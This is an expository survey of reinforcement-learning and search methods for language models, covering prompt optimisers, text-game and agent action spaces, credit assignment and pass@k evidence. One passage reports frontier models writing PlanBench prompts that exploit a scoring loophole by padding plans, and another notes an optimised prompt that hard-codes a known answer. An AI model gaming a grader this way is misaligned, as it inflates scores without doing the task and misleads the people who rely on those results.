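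GEPA starts with a pool containing one simple prompt and repeats a loop until it runs out of budget. It picks a prompt from the pool, runs it on three training questions, and collects the task model's reasoning, the scores and any written feedback from the grader. A language model reads this material and proposes a revised prompt, which GEPA runs on the same three questions. If the score doesn't improve, GEPA drops the revision. Otherwise it tests the revision on a full validation set and adds it to the pool. At the end, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average validation score.

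Always revising the best prompt can trap a search in a single approach. To maintain variety, GEPA keeps every prompt that is the best so far on at least one validation question, unless another prompt makes it redundant. Suppose prompt A solves questions 1 to 7 of ten, B solves 8 to 10, and C solves only 1 to 3. GEPA drops C because A solves every question that C does. It keeps B despite its low average, and revises A 70% of the time and B 30%. On four tasks, this rule gained 12.4 points over the starting prompts without changing the writer's weights, compared with 6.1 for always revising the best prompt and 5.1 for keeping the top four.

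Agrawal and colleagues also compared GEPA with GRPO on six tasks, using Qwen3 8B, an open model from 2025. From a baseline average score of 45.2, GEPA reached 54.9, and GRPO reached 48.9 with several times as many rollouts. GRPO scored higher only on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems (38.0 against 32.0).

GRPO adjusted the task model's weights, while GEPA left them unchanged and rewrote the instructions, so this comparison doesn't test a trained prompt writer against an untrained one. It also doesn't compare action spaces, because both methods worked with free text. The methods also received different information. On HotpotQA, where a question requires facts from several documents, GEPA's feedback listed the relevant documents that the system had not yet found, while GRPO received only a number. GEPA's largest lead over GRPO, 19 points, was on this task.

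### Training a writer on the same kind of evidence

In *RLPE*, Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion weights, to write prompts and tested it against GEPA. The writer reads ten traces, each showing a question, the task model's reasoning and reply, the verdict and the correct answer, then writes one prompt for the whole benchmark. The task model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, answers the same ten questions again with the new prompt, and its accuracy is the writer's reward. A badly formatted prompt earns a reward of −0.1.

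Training used GRPO with no KL penalty. Each of the 50 steps had 32 groups of eight prompts, for 12,800 rollouts in total. Singhal and colleagues trained a separate writer on each of three benchmarks: Enigmata (puzzles), BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH, multi-step reasoning) and PlanBench (plans for stacking blocks). They held out a fourth, JustLogic, to test whether the skill carried over.

The table gives the share of correct answers, with some baseline and untrained scores recomputed from the reported gains. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, two leading models of mid-2026, wrote prompts from the same ten traces without training. GEPA used GPT-5.6 Sol to write its revisions.

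| Source of the prompt | Enigmata | BBEH | PlanBench | JustLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline prompt | 0.348 | 0.153 | 0.052 | 0.484 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 0.403 | 0.197 | 0.223 | 0.500 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained | 0.516 | 0.275 | 0.466 | 0.530 to 0.544 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.448 | 0.230 | 0.435 | 0.596 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.414 | 0.222 | 0.581 | 0.554 |
| GEPA | below 0.516 | below 0.275 | 0.508 | 0.655 |

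The second and third rows are the best evidence that training helps. Both used the same model and instructions, with the same freedom in what to write, and training more than doubled the gain over the baseline on all three benchmarks where they were compared.

The wins over GEPA on Enigmata and BBEH are also stronger than they look, because GEPA had a far more capable writer and used more than 500 validation questions to choose its final prompt. Both methods had the same 1,000 or so training questions. The trained writer's score is an average over ten prompts, with no selection.

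The trained writers lost to GEPA on JustLogic, but GEPA had the advantage of searching on JustLogic itself, with 4,900 questions to learn from and 490 for selection. The trained writers had never trained on that benchmark and saw only ten traces from it per prompt. GPT-5.6 Sol is the fairer comparison because it saw the same ten traces, and it also beat the trained writers. Training seems to have made the small model much better at particular benchmarks but only slightly better at writing prompts in general.

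PlanBench shows how narrow the trained writer's search could be. The version used in training accepts any valid plan, however long. Many of the frontier models' prompts took advantage of this by telling the task model to put every block on the table and rebuild from there. One added that "extra moves cost nothing". The trained writer never found this strategy in 12,800 rollouts, although its action space allowed it and its instructions stated that a plan did not have to be the shortest. Many of its prompts pushed for short plans instead.

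Singhal and colleagues noticed the loophole only after training, so the table shows scores on a stricter version that accepts only the shortest plans. On the version used in training, the scores work out to about 0.63 for the trained writer, 0.67 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.78 for Claude Opus 5.

The trained writer could also revise prompts, although it had not been trained to. Its revisions of the untrained model's Enigmata prompts raised the score by 9.6 points, compared with 2.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol's revisions. But the trained writer's revised prompts scored about 0.50, slightly less than those it wrote from scratch, so it may have been replacing the old prompts more than repairing them. Revising its own prompts raised the score by less than 3 points on every benchmark.

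The Enigmata writer transferred unevenly to other task models. Singhal and colleagues gave it traces from five new models and measured the average change in score from the baseline prompt. The larger gpt-oss-120b gained 12.3 points and GPT-5 nano gained 1.2, while Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 1.7, GPT-5.4 nano lost 2.7 and Gemma 4 26B lost 3.4. The best of ten prompts still raised GPT-5 nano's score by 8.5 points and Gemma's by 2.8, but a user would need to test all ten to find it. Much of what the writer learned was apparently specific to the gpt-oss models.

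### Which questions give a usable signal

Before training, Singhal and colleagues removed questions on which better prompts made no difference, which was up to half the data for some benchmarks. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, explain why the choice of questions matters. At each training step, a writer proposes 16 prompts, and GRPO compares their scores. Those scores differ partly because some prompts are better and partly because the task model gets some answers right by chance.

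For a single question, let $p_n$ be the true success rate with prompt $n$, $\bar p$ the average over $N$ prompts, and $M$ the number of answers sampled per prompt. The expected variance of the measured scores is $V_{\text{luck}} + V_{\text{real}}$, where

$$V_{\text{luck}} = \frac{1}{M}\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} p_n(1-p_n), \qquad V_{\text{real}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}(p_n-\bar p)^2.$$

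The first term comes from luck and the second from real differences between the prompts.

If the success rates of 16 prompts average 50% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the real differences between prompts contribute 0.01 to the variance of their measured scores. With two answers per prompt, chance contributes about 0.11, eleven times as much. Using 128 answers per prompt reduces this to about 0.002, but scoring each prompt then takes 64 times as much compute.

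Adding more questions also averages out luck, but it can shrink the differences between prompts' average scores. Gao and colleagues found this on AIME, where a prompt that helps with one mathematics problem may hurt on another. On IFBench, which tests whether a model obeys precise formatting rules, a good prompt tends to help with most questions, and a larger training set does no harm.

The p1 method therefore trains on very few questions, two by default. It scores a set of initial prompts on every question and picks the pair of questions on which the prompts' scores differ most, after subtracting the estimated variation due to chance. The 30 problems of AIME 2024 allow 435 pairs. In the main test, a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 served as both the prompt writer and the task model.

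| Method | AIME 2025 | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 47.0 | 35.0 |
| GEPA | 46.9 | 39.1 |
| Trained writer, all questions | 47.2 | 39.5 |
| Trained writer, selected questions | 54.0 (2 questions) | 37.4 (16 questions) |

On AIME, neither GEPA nor ordinary training gave a useful gain, while training on two well-chosen problems raised the score by 7 points to 54.0. That gain depends heavily on which problems are chosen, as 54.0 is the best result from five selections. Another pair reached 50.1, and the two single problems gave 47.8 and 45.0, the latter worse than no optimisation. On IFBench, training on fewer questions led to overfitting. GEPA and the writer trained on all IFBench questions differ by about a third of a point, or one question out of 294.

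### Keeping several good prompts

GEPA protects variety through its pool. A trained writer has no such protection, since reinforcement learning keeps shifting probability towards whatever scored best. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *GFLOWPO*, changed the objective so that the writer produces prompts in proportion to their reward. For a prompt $z$, the target is

$$\pi_\theta(z) = \frac{A(z)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{Z},$$

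where $A(z)$ is the number of training questions the task model gets right, plus a small constant, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the untrained writer and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. If only three prompts were possible, all equally likely at the start, and they got 30, 30 and 15 questions right, the trained writer should produce them 40%, 40% and 20% of the time. A writer trained only to maximise the reward would have no reason to keep the third prompt, or to keep both of the first two.

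Training minimises the squared difference between the logarithms of the two sides of the equation. The equation must hold for every prompt, including old ones, so GFlowPO draws about half its training samples from a store of prompts it has already scored. PPO and GRPO learn from fresh samples, which must be scored first, and scoring is the step that takes the most compute.

Accuracy has less influence on the target than "in proportion to reward" suggests. Doubling the number of correct answers only doubles a prompt's probability, but the untrained writer's probabilities for two 150-token prompts can easily differ by a factor of thousands. Ordinary reinforcement learning has the same optimum if the reward is $\log A(z)$ and the KL penalty has $\beta = 1$. GFlowPO therefore ties its writer closely to the reference model, whereas RLPE and p1 use no KL penalty.

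GFlowPO moves its search by regularly inserting three earlier prompts into the writer's instructions, two picked at random from the store and one from the five best so far. This shifts both the writer and the reference model. In a test on ten text-generation tasks, the basic version averaged 74.4%. Reusing stored prompts for training alone raised the average to 75.2%, while updating the instructions alone, which changes no weights, raised it more, to 78.0%. Using both raised it to 80.2%.

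The system also benefits from sampling prompts from the untrained writer before training starts. Without that step, the average fell to 74.3% for the same total number of prompts. Most of the drop came from one task, choosing the larger of two animals.

Cho and colleagues report that GFlowPO scored higher than GEPA on most benchmarks: 78.7% against 75.2% on six classification tasks, 65.0% against 49.8% on 24 small language tasks, and 50.5% against 42.9% on AIME 2025. GEPA was slightly ahead on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (56.3% against 55.6%). When both methods sampled the same number of prompts, GEPA often found good ones early and then levelled off, while GFlowPO kept improving. The experiments used models of 2 to 11 billion weights, and Cho and colleagues note that small models often do poorly as prompt optimisers without training. GFlowPO's advantage might shrink if GEPA used a stronger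 model to read the failures.

### What the prompts look like

Singhal and colleagues published only one trained prompt in full. It is written in plain English, forbids guessing and words such as "probably", and requires the task model to trace every step. They chose benchmarks on which gpt-oss-20b does better when it reasons for longer, and the reward did not penalize length, so part of the gain may come from making the model reason more.

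They did not measure readability or variety, so they have no figures to compare with the perplexity reported for RLPrompt's gibberish. The objective had no KL penalty or other term to keep the text fluent. The text probably stayed fluent because the writer already favoured clear instructions and the task model responded to them.

Readable prompts can still be strange. The best p1 prompt instructs the task model to write down raw, unedited thoughts, including dead ends and doubts. The one that scored 50.1 asks for reasoning that is "messy, unprofessional, and clearly flawed", yet it still beat the untrained prompts. GEPA's prompt for the same task contains the worked solution to one AIME 2024 problem and ends by telling the model that the final answer must be 23.

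Some GFlowPO prompts stop mid-sentence. Others contain remarks such as "Good job by your friend!", left over from instructions that describe a friend solving the examples. One prompt for subtracting numbers includes an instruction to subtract a further 8, but it still scored 100%. The task model may be relying on the worked example that follows the prompt.

Agrawal and colleagues demonstrated the opposite effect by running GEPA with the reward reversed. The resulting prompt mixed facts about honey, the Nile and dolphins into an ordinary formatting instruction. It is easy to read, but few people would predict its effect. With this prompt, GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model copied the answer placeholder instead of filling it in.

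### What each method costs

The published budgets use different units. A rollout in GEPA is one run of the system on one question, while a rollout in RLPE is one prompt, which the task model then uses to answer ten questions. Counting answers from the task model makes the budgets easier to compare.

| Method | Answers from the task model | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| GEPA | 1,839 to 7,051 per task with Qwen3 8B | $86 for six tasks with GPT-4.1 mini |
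| RLPE | About 128,000 per benchmark | 45 to 70 GPU-hours on B200 chips |
| p1 | 512 per training step on AIME | Up to 288 GPU-hours on H100 chips |
| GFlowPO | About 12,800 before training starts, with 32 training questions | About 2 GPU-hours on a B200 chip |

RLPE's training thus used at least 18 times as many answers as GEPA did in any of its original Qwen3 runs. Most of GEPA's answers went into validating candidates, and finding the best prompts took only 79 to 737 answers to training questions. In their comparison, Singhal and colleagues ran GEPA at its highest budget setting but did not report how many rollouts it used. Gao and colleagues controlled the budget better by limiting every method to three days on four GPUs.

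A trained writer needs only ten traces and one generation to produce each new prompt, so its training compute can be spread over many prompts. That helps only if the writer remains useful on new tasks and task models, which is doubtful so far given RLPE's losses on JustLogic and on three of the five new task models. GEPA has to repeat its search for each task, but it works with any model that can read the failures.

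The RLPE experiments also don't test GEPA with the untrained Qwen3.5-9B writing its revisions and a budget of 128,000 answers. That comparison would separate the effects of training and search more cleanly. If GEPA still scored below 0.516 on Enigmata, neither a weaker writer nor a smaller answer budget could explain the gap.

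## Fixed menus and free commands in text games and agent tasks

A task model will attempt an answer to almost any prompt, so almost every prompt produces a score that training can use. In a text adventure, by contrast, the player reads a description of a scene and types a command, and most strings of words have no effect on the game.

The text adventure Zork I has a vocabulary of 697 words, which allows $697^4$, or about $2.4 \times 10^{11}$, four-word commands. *Keep CALM and Explore* (Yao, Rao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a living room where a rug hides a trap door. The command "move rug" uncovers the door, while random words from the game's vocabulary produce commands like "north a" or "eat troll with egg". If 100 of the four-word commands had an effect in that room, an agent trying 1,000 random four-word commands per second would take about 27 days on average to find one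 of them.

### Templates and lists of valid commands

*A Survey of Text Games for Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (Osborne, Nõmm and Freitas, 2021) distinguishes three ways to set up an agent's choice of command. The agent can write a command word by word, fill in a template such as "take ___ from ___", or pick from a list of complete commands.

Templates remove the ungrammatical strings. A game with 697 words and 200 templates of two blanks each would have $200 \times 697^2$, or about 97 million, possible commands. That is roughly 2,400 times fewer than the number of four-word strings, but most of the commands still make no sense (e.g. "take fridge from apple").

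A list of valid commands also removes the useless strings. Microsoft's *By making text-based games more accessible to RL agents* introduced Jericho, a toolkit for training agents on text adventures written for human players. Besides templates, Jericho can supply every command that would change something in the current scene. To find these commands, it tries combinations of verbs and objects, checks whether the game's internal record of objects has changed, and restores the saved game after each attempt.

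Researchers call this list a handicap, meaning extra help, because human players don't get one. Few programs outside Jericho can be rewound after every trial command. Even Jericho's check may miss some commands that work, and it takes at least as long as having a small language model suggest commands.

### Candidates from a language model

Yao and colleagues replaced the list with suggestions from CALM, a version of GPT-2 with 117 million weights. They trained it on 426 transcripts of people playing 590 text games, none of which were among the 28 test games. CALM takes the last two scenes and the command between them, then proposes the 30 commands to which it assigns the highest probability. A second network picks one of them.

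The second network estimates a value $Q(o,a)$, the future score that the agent can expect after giving command $a$ in scene $o$. After each command, training moves the estimate towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a' \in \mathcal{A}} Q(o', a'),$$

where $r$ is the points just earned, $o'$ is the next scene and $\gamma$ is a discount that makes later points count for less. The maximum requires a value for every command in the set $\mathcal{A}$, which is impossible for $2.4 \times 10^{11}$ commands and easy for 30.

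The table compares CALM with three earlier agents. The average is the share of each game's maximum score, taken over all 28 games.

| Agent | Source of its commands | Average | Detective (max. 360) | Zork I (max. 350) | Pentari (max. 70) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIL | Handwritten rules | 5.6% | 136.9 | 10.3 | 0 |
| CALM | 30 candidates from GPT-2 | 9.4% | 289.7 | 30.4 | 0 |
| KG-A2C | Templates, with valid commands as a guide in training | 10.8% | 207.9 | 34.0 | 50.7 |
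| DRRN | Jericho's list of valid commands | 13.0% | 197.8 | 32.6 | 27.2 |

DRRN and CALM use the same kind of value network, so the 3.6-point difference between their overall averages measures the benefit of a perfect list. But on seven games, CALM scored higher with its shorter list of plausible commands than both agents that relied on Jericho's complete list. Yao and colleagues suggest that this is because CALM leaves out commands that are valid but pointless, such as "throw egg at sword", which people never type.

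The candidate list can also be too short. With 10 candidates the average fell to 5.6%, compared with 9.6%, 9.4% and 9.2% for 20, 30 and 40, because the most likely commands are simple ones like "east". GPT-2's weights stayed fixed during play, so the agent could not learn to use a command that was never on the list.

The list limited CALM's scores, but so did the agent's learning. CALM's best scores at any point in training averaged 14.7%, compared with 9.4% at the end. The agent had found better sequences of commands but failed to learn them, and no change to the action space would fix that.

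Without the transcripts, GPT-2 didn't produce commands the games could parse. Later models need less help, and the agents in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* write their own commands in TextWorld.

### Scoring a menu

CALM leaves the final choice to a separate network. In GLAM (2023) and TWOSOME (2024), the language model makes the choice itself and learns from the results, but only among commands on a menu that people have written. Wen, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcing Language Agents via Policy Optimization with Action Decomposition*, explain how the two systems work. For each command $a$ on the menu $\mathcal{A}$, the model computes $\pi(a \mid o)$, the product of the command's token probabilities. A product shrinks with every extra token, so TWOSOME corrects for the length $L(a)$:

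$$P(a \mid o) = \frac{\pi(a \mid o)^{1/L(a)}}{\sum_{a' \in \mathcal{A}} \pi(a' \mid o)^{1/L(a')}}.$$

Suppose a menu has two commands, one with two tokens of probability 0.5 each and one with four tokens of probability 0.6 each. The raw products are 0.25 and 0.13, which would give the short command a 66% chance. Correcting for length changes the scores to 0.5 and 0.6, which gives the long command a 55% chance.

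With a fixed menu, the policy can never give an invalid command, since anything off the menu has zero probability. But the model has to score every entry at every step, and somebody has to know the entries in advance. Neither is possible if the action is a computer program, because there are far too many programs to list.

### Credit inside a command

Updating a command as a whole also fails to separate the words that matter from those that don't. The options "walk to kitchen", "walk to bedroom" and "walk to bathroom" differ only in the last word, but raising the probability of the first command doesn't determine how much of the increase goes to "kitchen" and how much to "walk to".

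One remedy is to treat each token as a separate step, but discounting at every token leaves early tokens with less credit. With $\gamma = 0.95$ per token, the first token of an eight-token command gets credit for 70% of the command's reward, while the first token of a 128-token program gets 0.15%. Long commands also look worse than short ones that achieve the same thing. Removing the discount leaves the agent little reason to finish quickly. In a simulated kitchen task, both TWOSOME and Wen and colleagues' own method performed much worse without a discount.

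Their method, POAD, applies the discount between commands but not within them. The critic learns a value for each partial command. Let $V_j$ be its prediction after the first $j$ tokens of a command that is $n$ tokens long. Training moves each prediction towards a target:

$$V_j \to V_{j+1} \ \text{ for } j = 0, \dots, n-1, \qquad V_n \to R + \gamma V_0^{\text{next}}.$$

Here $R$ is the reward for the finished command, and $V_0^{\text{next}}$ is the critic's prediction just before the next command begins. In the simplest version, a token's credit is the change in value it causes. If the critic predicts 0.5 before the command, 0.5 after "walk to" and 0.8 after "kitchen", then "walk to" gets no credit and "kitchen" gets 0.3.

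Wen and colleagues argue that this reduces the problem from $|\mathcal{V}|^{n}$ choices to $n \times |\mathcal{V}|$, where $n$ is the number of tokens in the command and $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the size of the vocabulary. For an eight-token command and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, that is 256,000 instead of about $10^{36}$. The smaller number somewhat understates the difficulty, because the value of a token depends on all the tokens before it, so the critic still has to generalise from the few texts it has seen to the many it hasn't.

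POAD was first tested with LLaMA2-7B, a 2023 model, in two simulated environments: Overcooked, where the agent makes salads, and VirtualHome, where it does household tasks. In each situation, the agent chose from a menu of about ten commands, each 5 to 10 tokens long. POAD's final performance matched or exceeded TWOSOME's, and it learned faster and varied less across three random seeds. Treating every token as a discounted step gave worse results than POAD.

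The trained agents then faced six new household tasks, such as heating a pizza instead of a pancake. TWOSOME, the discounted token method and POAD all succeeded every time within 50 steps, so they differed only in speed. The untrained model succeeded 15% to 61% of the time. POAD had the highest return on five of the six tasks, including heating cheese, where it scored 0.755 against TWOSOME's 0.712. If the scores use the same 0.95 discount as training, POAD finished that task about one step sooner.

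The second test had no menu, so TWOSOME could not run. CodeLLaMA-7B wrote programs of up to 128 tokens to classify data from six datasets, and could revise them after seeing error messages. The reward was the program's accuracy, between 0 and 1, or −1 if it crashed. POAD beat the discounted token method by a wider margin than it had on short commands, as expected from the arithmetic of discounting.

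POAD's best programs also scored higher on all six datasets than CAAFE, a system in which GPT-4 wrote code to prepare the data for a classifier that people had chosen. On one flight-delay dataset, POAD scored 0.664 and CAAFE 0.620. The comparison gives POAD an advantage, because its figure is for the best program found in a run of 10,000 steps, and the search rewarded programs for the same kind of score. The experiment does show that a 7-billion-weight model can learn from free-form actions in two to three hours on one GPU, given suitable credit assignment. No menu was possible for this task, so the experiment could not test whether one would have been better.

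### Long reasoning before short commands

POAD's agents produced commands without first reasoning in writing. Most agents now write out their reasoning first, and the command is a small part of their output. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that commands made up between 2.6% and 15.3% of the tokens in four environments before training. PPO and GRPO normally give each token equal weight, so most of the update applies to the reasoning.

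He and colleagues looked for the tokens that best indicated where there was something to learn. They ran the agent several times from each starting point in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and recorded how much the reward varied. They also measured uncertainty at each token, using a frozen copy of the model. Average uncertainty over the command tokens had a correlation of 0.54 with the variation in reward, while the correlation for the reasoning tokens was about zero.

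Their method, ActFocus, multiplies each token's part of the update by

$$w_t = \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{for reasoning,} \\ 1 + \beta\,\sigma\!\left(\dfrac{E_t - \mu_E}{s_E}\right) & \text{for commands,} \end{cases}$$

where $E_t$ is the uncertainty measure, $\mu_E$ and $s_E$ are its mean and standard deviation over the command tokens in the batch, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The setting $\alpha$ is below 1 and $\beta$ is above 0. If commands are 4% of the tokens, an $\alpha$ of 0.1 alone would raise their share of the total weight from 4% to 29%.

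With PPO, ActFocus raised the success rate of a 3-billion-parameter model on Sokoban from 26.2% to 37.5%. The largest gain was on Sudoku, where a half-billion-parameter model improved from 16.2% to 81.4%. The average gain was 17 percentage points with PPO and 35 with GRPO. With GRPO, ActFocus also reduced the loss of performance late in training.

The gains are better evidence than the correlation, because the model can choose a command while reasoning, before it writes it, and averaging uncertainty over hundreds of reasoning tokens could easily hide the few that mattered. Still, the results suggest that an agent with a wide choice of actions can learn slowly because most of the update goes to tokens outside the command.

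### Pooling rewards over similar utterances

An agent in a negotiation has no menu to choose from, and almost any sentence is a legal move. Learning is difficult because the agent hardly ever says the same thing twice. If each sentence appears only once, in a game that ended in a win or a loss, its reward depends more on the luck of that game than on the sentence.

*ARIA* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by grouping sentences that mean roughly the same, such as two ways of offering a concession to encourage one in return. An embedding model turns each utterance into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a clustering algorithm sorts the utterances into $k$ groups. Each utterance then receives the average reward of all utterances in its group that followed the same sequence of groups. If four similar opening offers led to two wins and two losses, each gets 0.5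 instead of 1 or 0.

The gain is less noise. For a reward $A$ and a group $C$,

$$\text{Var}(A) = \text{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[A \mid C]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}(A \mid C)\big],$$

and averaging within groups removes the second term. The cost is bias, since a good sentence and a bad one in the same group get the same credit. The number of groups controls this trade-off. Standard measures of clustering quality favoured only two groups for negotiation, too few to separate different tactics. ARIA instead keeps splitting groups until further splits hardly change the averaged rewards.

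Pooling should help most early in a conversation. If utterances are sorted into ten groups, there are 1,000 possible sequences of three utterances but ten billion sequences of ten, so two long conversations will rarely match.

The main tests used Llama-3-8B, a 2024 model, with three rounds of 1,000 games and training. The table's first two columns show win rates in percent against three larger models, and the last two show the percentage of hidden words or cities the agent guessed. Step-wise DPO learns from pairs of better and worse moves.

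| Method | Bargaining | Negotiation | Twenty Questions | Guess My City |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 29.3 | 38.3 | 27.5 | 13.5 |
| ArCHer | 48.4 | 35.8 | 26.0 | 10.0 |
| Step-wise DPO | 50.1 | 42.4 | 27.5 | 11.5 |
| ARIA, one round | 53.2 | 45.8 | 28.0 | 29.0 |
| ARIA, three rounds | 58.0 | 48.8 | 34.5 | 36.0 |

ARIA had the best result in every column, although it led by just one game out of 200 on Twenty Questions after one round. ARIA makes only the credit assignment coarser and leaves the policy free to generate any text, so it gets some of the benefit of a small action space without restricting the actions.

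Pooling can only spread rewards the policy has already earned. With Qwen2.5-7B, ARIA raised the average win rate in bargaining and negotiation from 36.7% to 56.5%. With the 1.5-billion-parameter version, the rate rose only from 9.1% to 10.2%. That model almost never won at bargaining before or after training, so there were almost no rewards to pool.

### A menu that shrinks as the model tries it

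In *VAM* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), language models trained to choose chess moves explored more when their options were restricted. This is a counterexample to the apparent trade-off above, in which a menu improves reliability but reduces exploration.

Chess is convenient because the rules define a complete menu, usually of a few dozen moves, and an engine can score each one. Training usually involves listing the legal moves in the prompt, sampling a group of answers and applying GRPO. But a model may choose the same move in every answer, which leaves GRPO with no differences in reward to learn from.

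Verbalized Action Masking (VAM) adds a second list to the prompt, the moves that are currently allowed, and repeats these steps for each position:

1. The model gives eight answers, each with some reasoning and one move. A legal and allowed move earns the engine's estimate of the expected result, which is the chance of winning plus half the chance of a draw. Anything else earns a fixed penalty.
2. If one of the eight is the engine's best move, sampling stops.
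3. Otherwise, the software deletes the moves just tried from the allowed list and asks again, for up to four rounds.
4. GRPO updates the model on the groups from all rounds.

Suppose the model gives its most likely move a 90% chance and the best move a 1% chance. Eight answers then have a 7.7% chance of including the best move. If the software removes the most likely move and the model spreads its probability over the remaining moves in the same proportions, each answer has a 10% chance of being the best move, and eight more answers have a 57% chance of including it. The software blocks nothing while the model is writing, so the model can still name a removed move, but it learns not to because of the penalty.

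Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters on 100,000 positions. Before training, the smaller model found the listed solution in only 5.7% of 800,000 samples and the larger one in 8.9% of another 800,000, while random guessing among 30 moves would succeed 3.3% of the time. With the same number of training rollouts, models trained with VAM solved more of 10,000 new puzzles than models of the same size trained with ordinary GRPO. The 3-billion-parameter model trained with VAM also solved more than the 7-billion-parameter model trained without it.

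VAM also played better full games against Stockfish, a leading chess engine, at its lowest skill level. Play was scored by how much each move worsened the position, according to Stockfish at a stronger setting. For these games, the training positions came from play against an engine. Training on the fixed set of positions instead gave better puzzle results but worse games, so the choice of training positions mattered as well as the choice of moves.

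The experiment shows that restricting the allowed moves can increase exploration. The model tried a wider range of moves because the software removed those it had already tried and restored the full menu at each new position. A permanent menu without the best move would have reduced exploration, and the token masks that some algorithms learn during training might do the same.

But VAM doesn't show that menus beat free text, because the ordinary GRPO runs also had a list of legal moves. The two methods differ in other ways besides the shrinking list. VAM uses extra rollouts on positions where the model misses the best move, which concentrates training on the model's weaknesses. VAM's prompt also differs from the baseline's and describes the allowed moves as a shortlist of often promising ones. A run with the same prompt and extra rollouts, but no deletions, would isolate the effect of the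 deletions.

The method also depends on knowing the best move and having a complete list of options. Zhang and colleagues note that larger action spaces would need candidates generated on the fly. CALM is one example of how to do this, but the candidates may not include the best action.

### When a menu helps

None of these experiments trained the same language model on the same task with and without a menu, but a simple calculation indicates when the difference should be large. Let $p$ be the probability that a free policy writes the right text, and $S$ the total probability it gives to everything on the menu. If the policy must choose from the menu and keeps the same relative preferences, the right text has probability

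$$p_{\text{menu}} = \frac{p}{S}$$

if it is on the menu, and zero if it isn't.

A weak model puts most of its probability on texts that do nothing. If it writes a valid command 1% of the time and the right one 0.1% of the time, restricting it to a menu of the valid commands raises the chance of the right one to 10%. GPT-2 without the game transcripts was an extreme case. A stronger model that writes a valid command 95% of the time and the right one 20% of the time gains almost nothing, because the menu raises its chance of the right command only to 21%. For such a model, the risk that the menu leaves out the right command can easily outweigh the benefit.

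A menu is therefore useful when the model is weak and few texts are valid, provided that someone can list them. Where most texts are valid, as in negotiation, a menu excludes little. A fixed menu also won't help if the model knows the valid commands but keeps repeating one of them, because that command is on the menu. In that case, it makes sense to remove options after the model has tried them.

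Longer actions need more precise credit assignment. With ten short commands available, TWOSOME assigned credit to whole commands and still performed close to POAD. In a 128-token program or a long stretch of reasoning, a single reward has to be divided among many more tokens, and how it is divided may matter more than how many different texts the policy is allowed to write.

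## Whether training finds text the starting model rarely writes

A policy learns only from the texts in its rollouts. Singhal and colleagues trained each of their prompt writers on 12,800 rollouts. In a run of that size, a success with a probability of $10^{-4}$ per rollout should occur about 1.3 times on average, and there is a 72% chance that it occurs at least once. A success with a probability of $10^{-6}$ would occur in only about 1% of such runs.

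These figures assume the probability stays fixed, but training can change it. Suppose a solution needs 20 correct steps in a row and the model gets each step right half the time. The whole solution then succeeds about once in a million attempts. If training on easier problems raises the success rate of each step to 80%, the solution succeeds 1.2% of the time, and 12,800 attempts should contain about 150 successes. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) calls the exponential drop in success as solutions get longer a "multiplicative barrier" and argues that models overcome it by getting better at what they can already do.

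Since 2025, researchers have disagreed about how often this happens in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

### What pass@k measures

Most of the evidence uses pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers to a question is correct. Researchers sample $n$ answers, where $n$ is at least $k$, count the correct ones, $c$, and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

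The fraction is the chance that none of the $k$ answers drawn from the $n$ is correct. If 4 of 1,024 answers are correct, pass@1 is 0.4% and pass@256 is 68%. Pass@1 therefore measures how reliably a model answers correctly, while pass@k for a large $k$ roughly measures whether it can produce a correct answer at all.

Pass@k can overstate or understate what a model can solve. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. A score of zero doesn't prove that a model can't solve a question, since a model that solves it 0.2% of the time has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row. Pass@k also doesn't detect when a model learns a new way to solve a question it could already solve, because it only measures whether the question was solved.

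### Starting models that overtake trained ones

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared trained models with their starting models on mathematics, code and questions about images, with $k$ up to 1,024. The models had 7 to 32 billion weights and came mostly from the Qwen2.5 family. The trained models scored higher at small $k$, but the starting models overtook them as $k$ grew. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-weight starting model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at $k = 128$.

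One experiment tracked Qwen2.5-7B during GRPO training on 2,000 competition problems from Omni-MATH. The table gives its scores on 821 held-out Omni-MATH problems and on the easier MATH500.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
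| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Reliability improved mostly in the first 150 steps, before most of the loss in coverage occurred. On Omni-MATH, the last 300 steps raised pass@1 by 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4 points.

Yue and colleagues also listed which questions each model could solve. On AIME 2024, repeated sampling from the starting model solved 23 of 30 problems. The trained model solved 19, all among those 23. In a block of about 50 coding problems, another trained model failed to solve four that its starting model could solve, and solved one that its starting model could not.

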